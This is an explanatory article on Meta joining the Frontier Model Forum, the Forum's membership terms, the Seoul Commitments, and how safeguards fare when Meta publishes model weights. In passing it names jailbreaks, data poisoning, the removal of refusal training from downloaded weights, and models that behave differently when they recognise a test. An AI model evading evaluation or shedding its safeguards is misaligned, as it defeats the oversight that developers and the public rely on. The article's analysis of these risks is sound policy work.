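# Meta's membership of the Frontier Model Forum and its open-weight AI releases

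## How Meta came to join the Forum in May 2024

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body, funded by its member companies, that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Meta and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024. Meta was an unusual recruit because it was then the largest American developer releasing its best models for anyone to download, while the four founders kept their best models on servers they controlled.

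### Weights, hosted models and open source

A language model is essentially a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The model's weights are the numbers in that calculation, often billions of them. A program, rather than a person, sets them during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions improve. Training a leading model is expensive, but it produces a set of files, and anyone who has those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

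With a hosted model, the developer keeps those files. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), and every request passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts, correct a fault or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the files. Users can then run the model without the developer seeing how they use it, and can train it further, including in ways that remove its safety training. The developer cannot recall the copies. The same model can be available both ways. Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, was free to download but also ran on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where developers could add Microsoft's content filters (Meta, 2023).

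Open-source software is a narrower category, at least on the traditional definition, because its licence cannot restrict who uses the software or for what purpose. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence restricted both. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and that nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model. Meta also attached a list of prohibited uses. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was still far more open than other recent models of its quality. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted a group of researchers who called Meta's claim "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The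 term "open-weight" avoids this dispute because it refers only to the published files.

### The Forum's founding

On 26 July 2023, eight days after the release of Llama 2, Anthropic and the other three founders announced the Forum (Anthropic, 2023). Their joint statement, which Google published on its blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, to share knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, research (starting with a public library of tests for frontier models) and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks.

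Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to making them safe, and were willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The founders defined frontier models as large, versatile models more capable than "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, no model already in use could meet that definition, because it would itself be an existing model. The criteria contained no rule about model weights, so they did not bar companies that published them.

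Some early coverage was sceptical of the Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, treated it as a possible lobby. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, told him that lawmakers would have to guard against undue influence while relying on the companies' expertise. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules.

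### Meta's case for openness

Meta had moved to open release in stages. In early 2023 it licensed the first Llama for research only, VentureBeat reported. By Meta's count, it received more than 100,000 requests for access, but the model leaked online within a week of its launch, according to BBC News. Meta then allowed commercial use of Llama 2 and published the weights of both the base model and a version tuned for conversation. It released Llama 3, also with downloadable weights, in April 2024, a month before it joined the Forum.

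At a meeting hosted by US senators in September 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave four reasons for releasing AI models openly (Zuckerberg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*). He said it was better for American companies to set the technical standard than for foreign ones, and named a model from Abu Dhabi as the next leading open one. He said Meta could build in safeguards before release through its choice of training data and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and cloud providers could add filters to the versions most people would use. He also argued that open-source software was generally thought more secure because more people inspect it, and that open models gave smaller businesses tools they could not build themselves.

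Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had made the security argument in an opinion piece for the *Financial Times*. In a passage reproduced by Social Media Today, he wrote that it was a mistake to assume that releasing weights makes systems more vulnerable. He gave the example of BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot that outside researchers found they could trick into remembering misinformation. Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. The example partly supports his claim, because it shows that outsiders find faults that an internal team has missed. But the improvement came in the next model, and a person who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to upgrade.

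There was also a commercial case. Clegg argued that it was "not sustainable" to leave foundational technology with a few large corporations, as National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'* reported. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave Robison a less flattering version of this argument. He said Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that giving away a capable model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Meta's launch post for Llama 2 fits that reading, as it noted that React and PyTorch, two software frameworks Meta had given away, had become industry standards.

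None of this was a promise to publish everything. Zuckerberg told the senators that Meta were "not zealots" and would reconsider if systems came close to superintelligence. Clegg also acknowledged that far more powerful models might need a different response. In its October 2023 reply to the British government before the AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) wrote that not every model was suitable for an open-source licence. None of the three statements specified a capability level at which Meta would withhold a model.

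In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research agencies in favour of open AI development. The Alliance planned to produce safety benchmarks and evaluation standards, which overlapped with the Forum's work. It also planned to promote open models, which the Forum did not do. None of the Forum's four founders was on the Alliance's list of members, and Lazzaro noted the absence of the closed developers. But Clegg was accommodating in his statement for the launch, saying that sharing tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

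### How observers read Meta's absence

For ten months Meta was the most conspicuous company missing from the Forum, and outsiders offered several explanations. A report on the news site Voicebot, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Found Frontier Model Forum* (2023), suggested that the reason might be Meta's open-source approach or simply timing. Harrison Dupré described Meta's absence as a "snub".

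On the day the Frontier Model Forum launched, Stein-Perlman (2023) started a thread about it, *Frontier Model Forum*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A commenter, SammyDMartin, wrote that the partnership looked much better once he noticed that Meta was not in it. He took Meta to be "frozen out" and inferred that the partnership "isn't toothless" and that membership must involve giving up risky practices that Meta wanted to keep. He added that if Meta had joined without changing its approach, he would have suspected that the whole thing was for show.

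Meta's absence would be evidence that the Forum was strict only if Meta had been refused, or had stayed away because the terms were too strict, and there is no public evidence of either. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, replied that Meta did not seem to be frozen out and that he hoped it would improve and join. He did think Meta was weaker on safety than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, partly because it shared weights but also because, unlike those three, it did not seem concerned about catastrophic risk. Clegg's public remarks gave this view some support. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Clegg likened the alarm about AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle. But Stein-Perlman also thought Microsoft was bad on safety, and was surprised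 to see it among the founders. If he was right about Microsoft, a poor safety record did not keep a company out, and Meta's absence is little evidence of how strict the Forum was.

### The White House pledge

Earlier in July 2023, Meta had agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In the second, on information sharing, the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. Such a forum can also help its members share information about emerging risks and attempts to get round safeguards.

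The Frontier Model Forum matches that description closely, so Meta kept its promise by joining, though this does not show that it joined for that reason. The commitment sets no deadline and names no particular forum. When Meta reported on it to the British government in October 2023, it quoted the heading about information sharing but left out the sentence about a forum. As evidence, it cited the documents it had published with Llama 2: a research paper, a model card (a short technical summary), a guide for developers and the licence terms. Two months later, Meta could arguably have pointed to the AI Alliance as its forum. Other companies evidently saw no duty to join the Frontier Model Forum in particular. Nine more, including IBM and Nvidia, signed the White House commitments after July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,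 2025) checked all 16 signatories against public evidence up to the end of 2024 and found that none of those nine was a member.

Wang and colleagues found that the six Forum members, including Meta, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, compared with an average of 53%. Belonging to a forum could itself earn points, but only two of the 30 indicators concerned forums, so those points cannot account for much of the gap. A more likely explanation is that large developers with established safety teams publish more and join more forums. The study did not measure what Meta did before and after joining, so it cannot separate the effect of membership from the effect of being the kind of company that joins.

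The commitments did not restrict open release either. The third, on security, protects "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and leaves a company free to publish weights when it chooses. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Meta and ten other companies scored 0% on weight security in the study, which means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence of protection, not that they found the weights unprotected.

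### The announcement of 20 May 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* list the announcement that Meta and Amazon were joining under 20 May 2024. The Forum wrote that both companies had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of making safety mitigations part of development. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The wording was looser than in 2023, when members had to develop and deploy frontier models, because a company still working towards one could now qualify. The Forum did not publish the evidence that either company submitted.

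In its October 2023 document, Meta described red-teaming of Llama 2 by employees, contractors and outside firms, including tests of whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Meta called the findings marginal and said it had mitigated them. But a year after the commitments, Stein-Perlman told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a risk named in the White House text.

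In the announcement, Clegg said on Meta's behalf that the company had long been committed to "a safer and open AI ecosystem that prioritizes transparency and accountability", and that the Forum would let it continue that work with others in the industry, chiefly by working out and sharing best practices. He presented membership as a continuation of Meta's existing policy. He also presented openness as part of the safety goal rather than in tension with it, while Amazon's statement did not mention openness.

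Meta gave no fuller account of why it joined, or of why it did so in May 2024 rather than July 2023. Social Media Today connected the decision with the company's work towards human-level AI, but quoted nothing from Meta to that effect. The White House pledge is a plausible motive, though neither Clegg nor the Forum mentioned it in the announcement. Another possible motive is the Seoul summit. The day after Meta and Amazon joined the Forum, both were among the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the summit, as Besley (2024) reported in *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*. The two companies may well have planned both steps together, but no public statement confirms it.

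Reaction was muted. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* repeated critics' complaint that the Forum's goals lacked specifics, and said its commitments sidestepped stricter rules then before Congress. Neither Meta nor the Forum announced any change in how Meta would release its models, the subject of the test SammyDMartin had proposed ten months earlier.

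## What membership required of Meta

The Forum's published terms mostly covered what a company had to show to join, and put no limit on what Meta could do with its weights. At the Seoul summit the day after it joined, Meta made a separate promise that could, in principle, have stopped it from releasing a model.

### The membership criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page groups the criteria under capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. On capability, a company must give evidence that it has "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". A company between releases can meet this criterion because it only requires the ability to develop or deploy such models.

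The safety criteria require a member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. The member must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that the reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

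The membership criteria are fairly loose. A company must have a review process that could stop a release, but the process need never have stopped one, and the criteria name no level of risk at which it must. They also do not specify what the guidelines must contain or how much a company must spend on research. The Forum's founders and several philanthropies fund the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* does not list Meta among the fund's supporters, so membership evidently did not oblige Meta to contribute.

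Finally, a member must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and other activities, and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

Participation and funding are clearly continuing duties. The criteria on capability, safety reviews and research look more like conditions of entry, because each requires a company to "provide evidence", which an applicant can do once. Publishing guidelines falls in between, because a company can do it before joining but would no longer fit the description if it later withdrew them. The text refers throughout to "member firms", not applicants, so every criterion could be read as a standing duty. But the Forum has not described any renewal or periodic review at which a member would have to provide its evidence again.

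Meta may not have joined on exactly these terms. The oldest stored copy of the membership page dates from September 2024, four months after Meta joined. The Forum set up its criteria and application process for new members between July 2023 and June 2024, according to data from its US tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes such returns. Meta and Amazon were the only companies to join before the end of 2024, so the Forum probably applied those criteria to them. In its announcement that Meta had joined, the Forum mentioned work on frontier models, a record of safety mitigations and a commitment to contribute, which correspond to the three groups of criteria on the later page. No public document shows that the detailed wording, including the clause on delay and the three-year minimum, already applied when Meta joined.

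If the three-year minimum applied to Meta and ran from the day it joined, it ends on 20 May 2027. If it followed the Forum's financial year, which begins in July, it might end a few weeks later. Membership would not lapse then, but Meta could stop paying without breaking its commitment.

### What counts as a frontier model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum has used this wording since at least September 2024.

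The 12-month condition makes the Forum's definition much easier to meet than it sounds. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported that on 12 October 2026 Meta launched a new family of models that it said could compete at the technological frontier. To meet the definition that day, a Meta model had to beat only the models already in wide use by 12 October 2025, not anything OpenAI or Anthropic had released in the previous year. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still have a frontier model. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

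A model can also lose this status. Newer rivals enter the comparison once they have been out for a year, and the model may not outperform them. Losing the status would not by itself disqualify the developer, because the capability criterion concerns what a company can build or deploy.

### Governance and money

The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and similar bodies. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, runs it under a board of member-company representatives. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the tax return. The annual report for 2024–25 lists six directors, including Polina Zvyagina, a director of AI policy at Meta. Meta has the same formal say as any one founder, although the four founders together hold a majority. None of the listed directors is independent, and all of them work for companies that the Forum is supposed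 to make safer.

The Forum states that it does not lobby. This restricts the Forum and not its members, who remain free to lobby for themselves.

The Forum's budget is small. The annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2025, programmes took 61% of spending and administration 35%. The tax return for the year to June 2024 shows exactly $2,000,000 in membership dues and about $1 million in spending. The Forum had four members for most of that year and six in the next, so the totals would fit a flat annual fee of $500,000 per member, though neither document breaks the dues down by company. If so, Meta's three-year minimum would be about $1.5 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

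The Forum also had very few people to examine an applicant's evidence. It hired Meserole in October 2023 and its second employee in March 2024, two months before Meta joined.

### The information-sharing agreement

Ten months after Meta joined, membership acquired a more practical side. On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

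- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or data poisoning (tampering with its training data).
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

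Only members receive the information. The founders' 2023 plan was broader and also included channels to governments. The Forum has said, though, that it wants to refine the arrangement in a way that supports the wider field. Its staff spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Some legal protection was probably unavoidable, since competition law limits what rivals may coordinate on.

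The Forum calls the sharing voluntary. According to its public descriptions, signing the agreement gave Meta a protected way to warn competitors about a flaw but did not oblige Meta to report any particular flaw. The agreement could not have been a condition of joining in May 2024, because the members had not yet signed it.

### The Seoul Commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Meta, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ten of the 16, including IBM, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, did not belong to the Forum. Meta's promise at Seoul therefore did not depend on its membership and would still apply if it left the Forum.

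The commitments require more of a company than the Forum's criteria do. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. It then works out mitigations, and continues developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

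The pledge not to deploy is stronger than anything in the Forum's criteria, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company may later change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

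The Seoul definition of frontier AI covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", without the Forum's 12-month allowance. A Meta model that trailed the leaders by nine months could therefore count as a frontier model for the Forum but fall outside the Seoul Commitments.

On security, the signatories promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", the same phrase as in the White House commitments, so this clause also left Meta free to publish weights. A later paragraph on mitigations likewise refers only to "unreleased model weights". The pledge not to deploy may be more restrictive, because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model, at least on an ordinary reading. Meta would then have to withhold any frontier model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. However, the text does not define deployment or mention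 open weights.

Meta evidently saw no conflict between the commitments it signed and its open releases. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes statements from the signatories. In Meta's, Clegg presented Llama 3 and the company's openly released safety tools as progress since the previous summit. The Technology Innovation Institute, a signatory from the United Arab Emirates, reaffirmed in its statement that it would open-source its language models.

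| | Forum membership | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Show frontier capability and a safety record; publish guidelines; take part and pay fees | Set risk thresholds; withhold a model that cannot stay below them; publish a framework |
| Deadline | Evidence on joining; funding for at least three years | Framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; no end date for the rest |
| Who checks | The Forum on entry; no published procedure afterwards | Each company itself; it must explain what part, if any, outsiders play |
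| Penalty | None published | None in the text |

Meserole welcomed the Seoul Commitments and said the Forum looked forward to helping put them into practice. That gave the Forum a role in working out what a good framework should contain, but no authority to decide whether Meta had met the commitments.

### The objection about enforcement

Critics of such arrangements argue that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. In the same press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the Seoul Commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so each company has a reason to cut corners unless the same rules bind its rivals. Thomas wrote that the Forum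 cannot bind them because it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, and noted that Elon Musk's xAI had not joined.

Thomas compared the Forum with FINRA, the private body that American brokers must join to trade securities. FINRA writes binding rules, subject to approval by a government regulator, and can fine a broker, suspend it or bar it permanently. Its budget is about $1.3 billion, more than 400 times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025. Thomas proposed that Congress give the Forum similar powers under a new supervising agency.

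Three of the Forum's founders also seem to think the Forum is not enough. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the new body would have more power to enforce its standards than the Forum and might test models itself, and its first round of assessments would probably not include Meta. The three companies had first sought a joint framework with the government, but a White House plan for one stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that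 nobody had yet set out the new body's enforcement powers, and listed Clegg, who had by then left Meta, among the recent critics of industry self-policing.

In its defence, the Forum never set out to be a regulator. When Meta joined, the Forum described its work as sharing lessons and building a common understanding of how to evaluate and reduce risks. A lack of sanctions may even help with this, since a company has more reason to tell its rivals about a flaw in its model if they cannot punish it. Enforcement by competitors also has dangers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and 李 reported fears that the new body would make it harder for open-model developers to take part in setting standards. Meta would have had similar reasons to be wary of a Forum with enforcement powers.

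This is a reasonable defence of the Forum, but it also means that membership is weak evidence of how any one member behaves. A company can pay its fees, attend the workshops and learn from its rivals without following the practices the Forum recommends.

The Forum has not published a procedure for suspending or expelling a member either. Its membership criteria, governance page and annual report contain none. One may exist in its governing documents, but in the tax return it signed in February 2025, the Forum said only that it had spent its first year developing those documents, and referred readers to its web pages on eligibility and governance. If Meta had withdrawn its safety guidelines after joining, the Forum could have kept it as a member without breaking any published rule.

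## How the Forum's practices apply to open-weight models

The Forum has published no rule that forbids or limits the release of weights, and no conditions that members must meet before releasing them. In its June 2025 report on mitigations, it wrote only that developers of open-weight models "may have different practices" from those that offer models through an API, and did not describe those practices. It named best practices for different forms of deployment, including open-weight releases, as an area for future work.

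By 31 July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had still published no document devoted to open-weight models. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to that date, and none has open weights in its title. Some of the more recent documents mention open models in passing. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says open-source models can help people defend computer systems, and prescribes no particular combination of safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that open-weight models may heighten concerns about AI agents that work with little human oversight, because people could modify the models to get round their safeguards. It suggests better evaluation, monitoring and, for riskier work, restrictions on access, but does not suggest withholding weights.

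The Forum's director has been blunter about a narrower issue. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs against its provider's terms. The copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. He said that when somebody releases such a copy openly, people can misuse it without worrying about safeguards. He did not extend the point to open-weight models in general.

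### What remains of each safeguard

The June 2025 report sorts mitigations into five classes. They differ a good deal in how well they survive the publication of weights.

Capability limitation means keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, mainly by filtering its training data. The effect is built into the weights, so it remains when the developer publishes them. On a hosted model, the developer also controls any further training, which happens on its own servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering has other limits, as the Forum acknowledged: much dangerous knowledge is also useful in medicine or defence, and a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, considered it unclear how well filtering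 protects open-weight models trained on biological data. According to the Forum, developers rely more heavily on measures they apply after deployment. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of those measures.

Behavioural alignment trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well when it acts on its own. The effects of this training also remain in the weights when they are released, but it changes how the model responds more than what it can do, and people who have the weights can undo it with further training. In a July 2025 brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that refusal training "may be less robust for open-weight models". It said the same of hosted models that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own data). But the developer of a hosted model can screen that data or decline to offer fine-tuning, and can retrain the model when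 somebody finds a way round its refusals.

Detection and intervention require someone to monitor how a model is used. A developer that hosts its model can automatically check every request and answer, then block the answer, end the session or, in severe cases, alert the police. A developer whose model is downloaded and run elsewhere sees none of this traffic. Businesses that build products on the model can add their own filters, and Meta gives some away, including Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text. But these filters are optional, and someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not use them.

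Access control governs who can use a model and what the model can reach. A hosted developer can verify identities, reserve risky abilities for vetted researchers and open a new model to a few users at first. An open-weight developer can also start with a small group of testers, but after publishing the weights it can rely only on its licence. Whoever runs a copy decides who else may use it and which tools, files and networks to connect it to.

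Releasing a model's weights doesn't limit a developer's support for outside defences, because that support doesn't depend on controlling the model. The developer can still warn governments about threats, help companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, or build tools that find and repair software flaws. Publishing weights may help, since defenders can study and adapt the model. But the developer can only assist with these defences. When the Forum wrote its 2025 biology brief, no law required DNA suppliers to screen orders, and some did not.

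### When members share a flaw

The information-sharing agreement illustrates the difference. By February 2026, members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. If one member reports a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models, a company with a hosted model can quickly add a filter, then later retrain the model and withdraw the old version. Every user gets the correction, including those who never hear about the flaw.

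If Meta has published the model's weights, it can fix the copies it runs itself, publish a new version and alert the cloud companies that host the old one. It cannot recall other people's copies or make those people update. The main victims would probably be honest businesses that run an old copy, because their customers could use the jailbreak against them. Someone with bad intentions who has the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, since they can remove the model's refusals instead.

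Those businesses might not hear about the flaw through the Forum either. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum planned to extend it first to other frontier AI companies, not to the many firms that run downloaded models. A warning helps an open-weight developer most before a release, when the developer can still test the new model against every jailbreak its rivals have reported.

### Meta's two frameworks

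The Forum leaves release decisions to its members, so Meta's own rules matter most. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, as it had promised at Seoul. Meta (2025) started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical weapons to people with little skill, and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then sorted models into three levels by uplift, meaning how much they would help someone carry out a scenario. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, published on 7 April 2026, keeps the three levels but changes what puts a model in each and what Meta must then do.

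| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta may release the model. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy it. |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable a scenario. Meta does not release the model, limits access to a core research team and works to reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta deploys only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
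| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta stops development until it finds adequate mitigations. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in that setting. Meta continues development only if the risk is acceptable, and deploys only if it is moderate or lower. |

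Under Meta's 2025 test, a model reached the critical level only if it "uniquely enabled" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models from different companies could each stay below the critical level because the other existed. In 2026 Meta mostly replaced the phrase with "substantially contribute", defined as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can be a material factor even when another would do just as well, so more models should meet the new test.

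Meta also widened the range of models the rules cover. The 2025 framework, like the Seoul Commitments, covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. The 2026 version also covers models that are likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in a dangerous area, and models that Meta trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

The 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 version adds loss of control, which means people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks for two kinds of failure. It may no longer be able to judge a model's safety before deployment, for example because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or it may no longer be able to monitor the model in operation. Monitoring is an awkward standard for open weights because Meta does not monitor downloaded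 copies, and the framework does not explain who would.

In 2025 Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate, though it could resume work once it had identified adequate mitigations. In 2026 it renamed that measure "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high risk level it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Despite the new names, Meta still says it will continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so it must stop if it has no such safeguards.

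The new wording is stricter in that Meta must now have implemented and validated its safeguards, not just identified them, but it is looser in other respects. The table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels" during development, which is vaguer than the text that follows it. The 2025 version limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, whereas the 2026 version calls for "heightened access controls" without saying how many people may have access.

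In both versions, high and critical are hard to tell apart. In 2025 a high model was one that gave significant uplift towards a scenario, and a critical model was one that uniquely enabled it. Meta acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of uplift, and senior managers made the final judgement. If Meta found that other barriers still stood between a scenario and a catastrophe, it would add new scenarios to the framework and could then reclassify a critical model as high. In 2026 Meta added some numerical tests, but "substantially contribute" appears in the definitions of both levels. For loss of control, Meta decides between high and critical through further analysis of each model. The Forum's 2026 cyber report identifies a similar problem across the industry, where words such as "significant" leave developers to decide how much uplift is too much.

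The ambiguity mainly affects whether Meta may continue developing a model at the high or critical level. Under either version, Meta does not release the model or publish its weights until it has reduced the risk to moderate.

Both frameworks treat the form of release as part of the risk assessment, and neither has a separate rule on publishing weights. In 2025 Meta promised to consider whether risks would stay within its thresholds under the planned form of release, and to account for tools that could make the model more capable. The 2026 version is more specific. Before an open-weight release, Meta must consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training, and must itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it first released as a hosted service, it must update its published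 risk report. The 2026 version omits Meta's 2025 statement that it intended to "continue to openly release models".

The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. That is sensible, but the outcome depends on how rigorously Meta tests its safeguards. Meta gives an example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate level. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Meta may demand more where the form of deployment raises the risk, but it gives no separate figure for open weights.

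Existing open-weight models seem well short of that standard. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the best of them refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous topics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Meta also counts safe answers. A good score would show only how the model behaves as published, not after someone has retrained it.

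Few developers seem to test properly for the risks specific to open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss these risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four practices they had proposed. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Meta's promise in its framework to retrain a model before an open release addresses the same gap, but it is a statement of intent, while the study measured what developers did.

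### The marginal-risk argument

The main safety argument for open release concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools and models. If people can get the same dangerous help from a search engine or a rival's model, withholding one more model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

The Forum has endorsed this way of measuring risk, though not the conclusion about openness. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) called marginal risk "an appropriate approach" for major threats such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and gave the example of comparing an AI system with online search. For harms such as bias, the Forum thought the absolute level of risk might matter more. The comment covered the misuse of advanced models in general, whether hosted or open.

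The argument is strongest for a model that trails the frontier. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, with rare exceptions. An American company that withholds an equivalent model does not prevent anyone from obtaining the same abilities. SecureBio estimated that closed models were about four months ahead of open ones, and concluded that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free. The Forum's 2025 biology brief likewise warns that safeguards on proprietary models "may eventually become obsolete" if others build equally capable models without them.

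Marginal risk is a much weaker justification for the developer that publishes a new capability first, because no equivalent is yet available. Defenders can use even a four-month lead to repair software or improve screening.

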